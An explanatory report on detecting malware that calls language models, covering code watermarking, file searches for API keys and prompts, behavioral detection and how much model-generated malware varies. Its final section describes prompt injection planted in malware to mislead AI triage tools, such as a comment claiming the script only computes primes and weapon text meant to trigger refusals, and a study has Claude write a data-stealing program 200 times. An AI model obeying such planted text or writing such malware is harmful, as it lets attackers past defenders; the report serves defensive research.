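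Longer programs also help, because the marking software can repeat the mark more often. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) tested code from GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. GPT-4.1's programs were longer and had room for 92 bits on average, compared with 52 for Llama 4's. For GPT-4.1, the success rate was between 95.6% and 100% after most structural changes but fell to 78.8% after one kind.

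Other recent work tries to mark code without damaging it. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) uses the programming language's grammar to avoid favoring invalid tokens. *PromptMark* (2026) adds a watermark through instructions in the prompt, and its detector reads the first letters of names and comments. It reports AUROC scores of about 0.90 to 0.98, but a short command such as `ls *.py` has no comments or variable names to carry the mark.

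### Tracing code to a customer

A basic watermark can show that code came from a particular model, but not who requested it. In *MCGMark*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a watermark that includes the customer's identity, to trace malicious code. They tested it with 406 prompts based on real malware and on code from public repositories.

*MCGMark* embeds a 24-bit watermark in a program of at most 400 tokens. This worked for about 85% of the prompts, averaged over three models. With one model, it failed on 45 prompts, 17 of them because the code was too short. The detector read the mark correctly in 353 of the 361 programs that had one. In a separate test, the mark survived 1,147 of 1,200 edits, but these were simple changes such as renaming variables and adding comments. The researchers did not test whether the mark survives when another model rewrites the code.

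*MCGMark* uses half the bits in its watermark to correct errors, which apparently leaves 12 to identify the customer. Twelve bits can distinguish 4,096 customers, but a provider with a billion accounts would need 30. Marking also slowed the model, in one case from 14 seconds per program to 103. The delay would affect every request, because *MCGMark* marks harmless code too.

Marking everything could also lead to false accusations. A programmer might publish a harmless script that a model wrote, and an attacker might copy it into malware. The watermark would then correctly identify the programmer's account, even though the programmer had no part in the attack.

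### What happens to the mark during an attack

An investigator can test for a watermark only if the generated text still exists. Many of the programs described earlier use the model's answer immediately and do not need to save it.

| Program | What the model returns | What an investigator could test |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Short Windows commands | The commands, if security software recorded them |
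| HONESTCUE | Code that the malware compiles in memory | The code, if someone captured it before it disappeared |
| PROMPTFLUX | A new version of the malware's own code | The new version or the log of Gemini's answers |
| PROMPTSPY | A position to tap on the screen | Nothing long enough |
| Unit 42's GPT-4 dropper | Yes or no, with a reason | The reason, if the log survives, but it is probably too short |

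PROMPTFLUX is the most promising case for watermarking because it requests a whole program from Gemini. Rewriting would not necessarily remove the watermark, since Gemini does the rewriting and could mark each new version. But the malware contains Gemini's address and an API key, so an analyst with a copy would already know which model it used.

The investigator also needs access to the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that a provider could either publish it or keep it private and test texts on request. A public detector is more convenient, but attackers could use it to check whether their changes had removed the watermark. With private detectors, an investigator who doesn't know which model generated a command has to ask each provider in turn, and CLOSEDQUORUM alone can use four providers.

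#### Could a watermark stop a command?

To block a command, a detector would have to test it after it arrives and before it runs. An attacker won't put that check in the malware, so security software on the victim's machine would have to intercept the command. The software would need either the secret key or a connection to the provider's detector. Attackers could extract a key stored on millions of computers, and sending every command to a provider would reveal much about what people do on their machines.

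Even a perfect detector would show only that a model generated the command. Programmers who use coding assistants routinely run generated commands, so blocking all such commands would stop legitimate work. The provider would learn nothing by testing the command before sending it, since it already knows that its own model wrote the text. A watermark is therefore a way to trace an attack afterward.

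### Comparison with the provider's logs

A provider's request logs are usually better than a watermark for tracing generated code and commands. If the provider has kept the logs, it can search them for the generated text and find the account, the time and the prompt. This can work for a command of any length, although one as common as `ls *.py` may appear in thousands of customers' records. The investigator would then also need the time of the request or the identifier that came with the reply.

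If the malware contains an API key, the provider can look up the account without any of the generated text. If the attacker stole the key, the logs and a watermark that encodes the customer's identity would both lead to the key's owner.

In all the malware cases discussed so far, researchers relied on evidence other than watermarks, such as provider addresses, prompts in the files and intercepted answers.

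A watermark has the advantage of staying with the text. Xu and colleagues point out that logs don't accompany code that people reuse. Providers may also delete old logs. A watermark could still identify the model after the logs are deleted, and the provider wouldn't have to store customers' prompts. But a mark that contains the customer's identity creates a different privacy problem, because the provider could identify the customer as the author of any code they published anonymously.

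This advantage matters more when someone uses a model to write malware beforehand, because the finished program doesn't need an API key that investigators could trace. If the model that helped write FunkSec's ransomware had watermarked its output, the provider might have been able to confirm the model's role months later from a captured copy. But the developer would have had plenty of time to obfuscate the code or rewrite it with another model.

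### Watermarks in open-weight models

The standard watermarking method adds the watermark when software picks each token, and that software is separate from the model's weights. People who download a model choose their own software, so they can leave the watermark out. Hugging Face could have watermarked PROMPTSTEAL's commands while it was running Qwen for the attackers, but it couldn't have done so if they had moved the model to a rented server.

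A developer can instead try to build the watermark into the weights. One way is to train the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself, so that it favors green tokens without special software. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested the existing methods against four common changes: compressing the weights, deleting some of them, merging the model with another, and fine-tuning it. Most of the watermarks survived some of these changes, but they concluded that none was durable.

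Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, measured how much fine-tuning weakened a watermark in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Before fine-tuning, the detector recognized about 98% of the model's texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After the model was fine-tuned on a subject such as mathematics or German, the detector recognized 15% to 25% of its texts on that subject and 28% to 40% of its other texts. People who fine-tuned the model this way just to improve it would therefore weaken the watermark unintentionally.

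Scharff and colleagues then simulated merging during training, much as TAR's developers simulated fine-tuning attacks. At each step, they blended the model with its unmarked original and adjusted the weights so that the blend would still produce the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. The training covered only merging, and an attacker could modify the model in another way.

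In *SWaRL*, Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to watermark the code they generate, using compiler feedback to keep the programs working. They report that the watermark withstands changes to the code. To be useful against someone who has the weights, it would also have to withstand changes to the model. As with tamper resistance, attackers could still use older models that lack the protection.

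## Detecting programs that call models

Security software does not need the AI provider's help to look for malware that calls a model. It can search a program's file for the keys, prompts and addresses the program needs, or watch what the program does after it starts. Programs that call models are fairly easy to find, but it is harder to tell the malicious ones from chatbots, writing tools and coding assistants, which are far more numerous.

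### Searching files for keys and prompts

A program that uses a model often contains several traces that a YARA rule can match:

| Trace | What the rule looks for | Harmless files that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The format of a provider's keys | Apps whose developers left a key in by mistake |
| Provider address | An internet address such as `api.openai.com` | Any app that uses that provider |
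| Prompt | Text structured like a request to a model | Chatbots and writing tools |
| Local model | Names of model file formats or of software that runs them | Apps that use AI offline |

Keys are the easiest of these to recognize because each provider's keys follow a fixed format. OpenAI's contain the company's name in Base64, a way of writing data using 64 letters, digits and symbols. The encoded name is eight characters long, so a random Base64 string would match it at a given position about once in 64⁸ (280 trillion) tries. A match is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show why the file contains a key.

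Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research group, used rules like this in a year-long search of VirusTotal. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs, most of the files were harmless and contained leaked keys.

To narrow the search, the researchers looked for files with several keys, since malware might carry spares, according to Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*. They also searched for prompts and used a language model to judge whether each one was malicious.

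This led them to MalTerminal, which has GPT-4 write ransomware or remote-control code. MalTerminal contacts an OpenAI interface that the company has since deprecated, which suggests that the malware dates from before November 2023, according to eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory*. That would make it the earliest known malware of its kind.

A prompt's apparent purpose can be a poor guide to who uses the program. The search also found an assistant for penetration testers, whom organizations pay to attack their own systems, and tools for finding flaws in code. Alongside MalTerminal, the researchers found scanners called FalconShield that prompt GPT to judge whether code is malicious. A classifier given only FalconShield's prompt might reasonably label it a security product.

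A file scanner could miss PROMPTSTEAL because the malware's prompts request routine Windows commands. But the scanner can also examine the rest of the program, whereas a model provider sees only the request. A request to copy documents looks more suspicious next to code that uploads them to an unfamiliar server.

Anyone can write a simple version of these rules. MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, lists one from July 2026 that matches OpenAI's addresses or keys. Used alone, such a rule would flag many harmless programs.

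### Why most alerts could be false

Suppose a security company scans a million files, including 10,000 harmless programs that call models and 100 malicious ones. A rule flags all 10,000 harmless programs and 90 of the malicious ones, but misses the other ten because it can't read their traces. The company then applies a second test, such as a classifier that examines the prompt and surrounding code. This test keeps 90% of the malicious files and 1% of the harmless ones.

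| Stage | Harmless files | Malicious files | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs that call models | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Flagged by the rule | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second test | 100 | 81 | 45% |

The rule is right only 0.9% of the time. It does cut a million files to about 10,000, but picking model-calling programs at random would find malware slightly more often. The improvement comes from the second test, and its size follows from this formula:

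odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of malicious files kept ÷ share of harmless files kept)

Here that gives (90 ÷ 10,000) × (0.9 ÷ 0.01) = 0.81, or 81 malicious files for every 100 harmless ones.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last few malicious files. If the second test kept all 90 malicious files, the malicious share of the files left after both tests would rise only from 45% to 47%. If it kept 0.1% of the harmless files instead of 1%, the share would rise to 89%. The share also depends on how common the malware is. With 10 malicious programs in the million files instead of 100, it would be only about 7%.

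These invented numbers show why the same search can suit research but not automatic blocking. Researchers looking for new malware could examine 181 files by hand, and finding 81 malicious programs would be worth the effort. A product that automatically blocked all 181 would stop 100 harmless programs from working and still miss 19 malicious ones.

### CAIRN's filters and tiers

Cisco Talos's CAIRN toolkit, which found CLOSEDQUORUM, also applies a series of tests. Talos released the open-source toolkit in September 2026, and other researchers can inspect and adapt it (Markovic, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, 2026).

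CAIRN uses only metadata, which here means information that other tools have already extracted from a file. This includes readable text, antivirus labels and a record of what the file did in a sandbox. Researchers can therefore search a large collection without downloading or running any malware, but CAIRN can't find a trace that the earlier tools didn't record.

CAIRN has up to 24 filters for finding candidates. Besides those for provider addresses and local models, Fetterman describes one that finds Python scripts that load common AI libraries. Another looks for the format models use to call tools, but only in files that also contain terms related to attacks. YARA rules then sort the evidence into three tiers:

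1. The file contains traces of AI, such as a provider's address.
2. A combination of traces suggests that the program uses AI in an attack. For example, the file might also use a known method of contacting a command server.
3. The file matches the confirmed fingerprint of a named malware family.

The first tier is similar to the rule in the example above and would match many harmless programs. The second tier serves the same purpose as the second test. The third should produce the fewest false alarms, but it can recognize only malware families that researchers have already studied.

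CAIRN also links files that share a feature, such as a domain, the account that uploaded them or the set of system functions they load. An analyst who confirms one malicious file can follow these links to related ones, including some whose prompts looked innocent.

A count of CAIRN's matches would overstate how common run-time use is. Talos's definition of AI-integrated malware also covers programs that attack AI systems or steal the passwords and keys for them, and those programs don't need to call a model.

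#### What a file search can miss

Fetterman's statement that attackers leave these traces "unintentionally (and inevitably)" is true of most of the malware found so far, but the traces aren't always readable in the file. Splunk found a version of PROMPTSTEAL that stored its prompt in Base64. Anyone can decode Base64, but a rule that searches only for ordinary words would miss the prompt.

A malware file may not contain the API keys that the malware uses. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new Gemini keys through their command server while it runs, so the key in use may never have been in the original file. The public copy of CLOSEDQUORUM contained placeholder keys, which a search for real key formats could miss, although its provider addresses still revealed that it calls models.

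The file may also be gone. VOLTA deletes itself, according to Fetterman, so a scan after the theft might find nothing.

Malware can also appear to call a model when it doesn't. Akamai found malware that disguised its traffic as requests to a chat model. VirusTotal already marked that file as malicious, so ordinary detection had worked despite the fake AI traffic.

### Watching the program run

Even malware that hides its prompt has to send it to the model. The connection is usually encrypted, so a firewall can identify the provider but can't read the prompt. Security software on the machine can record which program opened the connection. An unfamiliar program that contacts OpenAI is worth checking, though it is normal for a browser to do so.

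Detecting model calls works best in an organization that knows which of its programs should use AI. It can allow only those programs to contact model providers, or require all model requests to go through one internal gateway and block any that don't. Most home users have no list of approved programs, so their security software would have to guess whether a new app has a good reason to use a model.

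PROMPTSTEAL's disguise as an image generator weakens this signal. Splunk found that one copy got its pictures through Hugging Face, the same service that supplied its commands. A user or administrator who had approved the app would expect it to contact Hugging Face.

The requests that Unit 42's GPT-3.5 infostealer sends to the model do almost nothing for the attacker, but they give security software an extra chance to notice the malware.

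#### From the model's answer to a command

The next signal is a program passing a model's answer to a command interpreter, which runs typed commands. Security software may not be able to read the encrypted answer, but it can record that a program contacted a provider and then started PowerShell, a Windows command interpreter, a second later. PowerShell can also pass a script to the installed antivirus software before running it, which lets the antivirus software examine generated code that was never in the malware's file.

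Coding assistants call a model and run the commands it generates many times a day. On a programmer's machine, an alert for this sequence would be nearly useless unless it took account of which program was responsible and what the commands did. The alert would be more informative on a hospital reception computer, where few programs legitimately run generated commands.

#### Ordinary signs of theft and encryption

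Security software can also look for malware's harmful actions rather than its use of a model. Ransomware has to change many files, and an infostealer has to read valuable data and send it somewhere. Splunk found that PROMPTSTEAL sends stolen data to its command server through a web request or SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines and transferring files.

| What PROMPTSTEAL does | Harmless programs that do something similar |
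|---|---|
| Contacts Hugging Face | AI apps |
| Runs commands from a model | Coding assistants |
| Copies many documents into one folder | Backup software |
| Sends them to an outside server | Backup software |

Few harmless programs do all of these things. An image generator has a reason to contact Hugging Face, but not to collect office documents and upload them over SSH. The combination is much stronger evidence of malware than any single step, but security software that waits for the upload may act too late to protect the documents.

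The value of detecting a request to a model depends on when the malware sends it. PROMPTSTEAL contacts the model before it collects anything, so blocking that request could prevent the theft. VOLTA contacts a model after stealing data, so an alert about its request couldn't prevent the theft, but it could prompt the victim to change their passwords before the attacker uses them. Since VOLTA deletes itself, the record of that connection might also be among the few clues left.

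#### Sandboxes need a working model

A sandbox can show all these steps safely, as long as the malware can reach its model. If the provider has already revoked the malware's API key, analysts can still read the prompt but can't see what code the malware would have received. Providers still shouldn't wait for the analysis before revoking the key, because revoking it protects victims. Analysts may instead need to send the prompt to the same model from their own account to see what kind of code it returns.

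A rule based on the exact commands from one successful run might fail on another victim's machine, because the model can answer differently next time. How often this happens depends on how much the generated code varies.

### How much generated code varies

*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having Claude Opus 4.6 write the same data-stealing program 200 times. The program had four parts: one found files, one encrypted them, one uploaded them, and one ran the other three in order. Software tested every part in an isolated environment, and the researchers kept only programs that worked.

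For the first 100 programs, the prompts described only what the code should do. For the other 100, they also included a record of the earlier versions Claude had written and an instruction to write something different.

The researchers compared programs by tree edit distance. This measure represents each program's structure as a tree and counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other, adjusted for size. Zero means that the structures are identical, and 1 is the maximum. These are the average distances between pairs of programs:

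| Part of the program | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that requested variety |
|---|---|---|
| Find files | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Encrypt files | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Upload files | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Run the other parts | 0.09 | 0.38 |

Claude produced quite varied code without being told to, except for the part that ran the others. When told to vary the code, Claude used a different design for every version of the encryption part. Each program cost $0.41 to $0.73, so an attacker could easily afford a new one for every victim.

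This variety hampered software that groups similar programs into families. When the prompts requested variety, the software left about 90% of the versions of three of the four parts ungrouped. A simple text search did far better. For the upload part and the part that ran the others, a single rule matched all 100 versions under either kind of prompt, and the remaining parts needed at most three rules each.

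The simple rules worked because every program used the same names for its files and for the functions that connected its parts. Hortea and colleagues call the variety among the programs "wide but shallow".

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The experiment required those fixed names so that the parts would work together, and the researchers expect detection to be harder for a program written as a single piece. They also tested the rules on the same programs they had used to choose them. To limit false alarms, they excluded patterns made up entirely of common programming terms, but that is a weaker check than running the rules on thousands of harmless programs.

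Claude wrote and tested all 200 programs before any attack, so the study is about help with development. Malware that calls a model while it runs contains code that sends the prompt and runs the answer. This code stays the same even if each answer is new, unless the malware also rewrites itself, as PROMPTFLUX was meant to.

#### Different code, similar behavior

The study measured only the text of the programs, but its description of the code offers some support for behavioral detection. With ordinary prompts, all 100 versions of the file-finding part used the operating system's own command for listing folders. Although the code around that command varied, security software would have observed much the same activity from all of them.

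The programs' behavior can change too. With ordinary prompts, every program uploaded files using the same network protocol. When the prompts requested variety, about a third of the programs used a different one. A rule that detected only the first protocol would have missed these programs, but a rule that looked for any new program uploading many files could still have caught them.

The researchers also tried the file-finding task with seven small local models. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts (5.1%). If attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 23% of the time. The same model achieved nearly perfect scores in the later study by Hortea and colleagues when its prompts included an algorithm and examples. The later task was also easier, since the model only had to list one folder's contents instead of searching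 subfolders and avoiding decoys.

By the study's measure, the small model's programs varied more than Claude's. The researchers attribute this to errors such as stray sentences and calls to functions that don't exist. A high variety score is therefore not evidence that a program is good at avoiding detection.

### Does malicious behavior stay detectable?

Arctic Wolf argues that AI "does not change the fact that malicious behavior stands out". Malware has to run no matter how the attacker gets the code, and most malware also has to survive a restart, contact a server or change files. Unit 42 reaches a similar conclusion from its 405 samples, although it doesn't say that any of those found on customers' computers called a model while running.

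Between February 2025 and February 2026, Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files that matched its rules for signs of AI use. Signature-based antivirus software had not flagged 39% of them at the time. The company then ran some of its samples in a laboratory. Its products blocked most of them before they could start, and detected others when they tried to survive a restart or insert code into another program's memory.

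The 39% figure suggests that signatures often miss new code, but some of those files may have been harmless or broken. Arctic Wolf found samples that crashed immediately because they tried to load a library that doesn't exist.

The laboratory results are limited evidence that the products can detect malware by its behavior, because a product that blocks a file before it starts does so without observing what it does. Only about 8% of the whole collection showed patterns of calling a model at run time, so most of the tested samples were probably malware that AI had only helped to write. Arctic Wolf was also testing its own products, and a test on malware alone can't measure how often they would interrupt harmless programs.

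It is hard to dispute that malware leaves a record of its activity if it steals or encrypts files on a monitored machine. There is much weaker evidence that defenders can tell this record apart from ordinary work quickly enough to prevent harm.

#### Harmless-looking steps

PROMPTSTEAL's commands are routine, and a model could generate different ones on each machine, so a rule that matches a fixed sequence might miss some of them. Defenders can instead look for the result, such as an unfamiliar program reading hundreds of documents, but backup and search software does that too.

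Conventional malware poses the same problem because it can contain the same commands. Using a model makes the problem worse only if the model adapts the commands to the machine well enough to blend in with normal activity. None of the documented attacks shows this happening, and PROMPTSTEAL's fixed prompts give the model little information about the machine.

#### Shared addresses and local models

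Malware's requests to a model provider are harder to block when harmless programs use the same address, but the malware's effects on files can still be detected. For example, an organization that needs access to OpenAI can still stop an unfamiliar program from uploading the organization's documents.

Malware that runs a model locally doesn't send model requests over the network. In their later study, Hortea and colleagues describe malware that carries a small model so that it can work without any outside connection. They tested only small models, partly so that loading one wouldn't trigger software that monitors memory use.

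The large model file and heavy processor use could still reveal such malware. Malware that steals data would eventually have to send it out, which would give defenders another chance to detect it. Malware that only destroys files wouldn't need a connection, so the main remaining sign would be its effect on files.

A more useful test would run, on the same kinds of computers, both malicious and harmless programs that call models. The harmless ones should include coding assistants, since they also read many files and run generated commands. Researchers could then report how many attacks the detector stopped, how much data had already left the computers, and how often the detector interrupted legitimate work. None of the studies described here measured all three.

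### Text aimed at AI analysis tools

Defenders increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files. A tool extracts readable text from a file and sends it to a model, which judges whether the file is malicious or explains what the code does. This creates a new weakness. The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, so it may follow text in the file that looks like an instruction.

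*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces this technique through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest is FRUITSHELL, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. Its script includes a comment telling AI tools that it only generates prime numbers and doesn't need analysis. The comment does nothing when the script runs. Over the next 15 months, at least four other attackers copied it into nine unrelated scripts.

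Later attackers tried to exploit AI models' refusals. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, by Ferreira (2026), describes malware containing text about making weapons, which is meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. Markovic reports in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) that Russian hackers put a similar request in a malicious script. ESET describes this kind of attack in *GuardBreaker*.

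*macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a backdoor for Apple computers that contains text aimed at AI models that sort suspicious files. SentinelLABS linked the backdoor to North Korea.

#### How well it works

In Talos's tests, the most effective of these techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favor in about 35% of runs. That is a serious failure rate for a company that relies on a model alone, but it matters less if other tools check the same file. If the model missed 35% of these files and a conventional scanner independently missed 10%, only 3.5% would get past both. The real figure could be higher, because the two might tend to miss the same files.

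The technique could also affect searches for malware that calls models. SentinelLABS's method gives a classifier the prompts found in suspicious files, and those prompts are instructions to a model. A poorly designed classifier might follow them instead of judging them, even if the malware's author had never thought about AI scanners.

Fetterman points out that the text must be readable for a model to act on it, so defenders can search for it too, and CAIRN has a filter for this. An exact-match rule can find copies of FRUITSHELL's comment, but detecting new wording may require a classifier, which must also process the hostile text safely.

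Fetterman recommends designing analysis tools so that the model treats text from a file as evidence and never as an instruction. A tool should also record a refusal as an unfinished analysis, not as a sign that the file is safe, and pass the file to another tool or a person. Behavioral detection gives some protection even when text in the file misleads the model, because a comment about prime numbers doesn't change what FRUITSHELL does when it runs.
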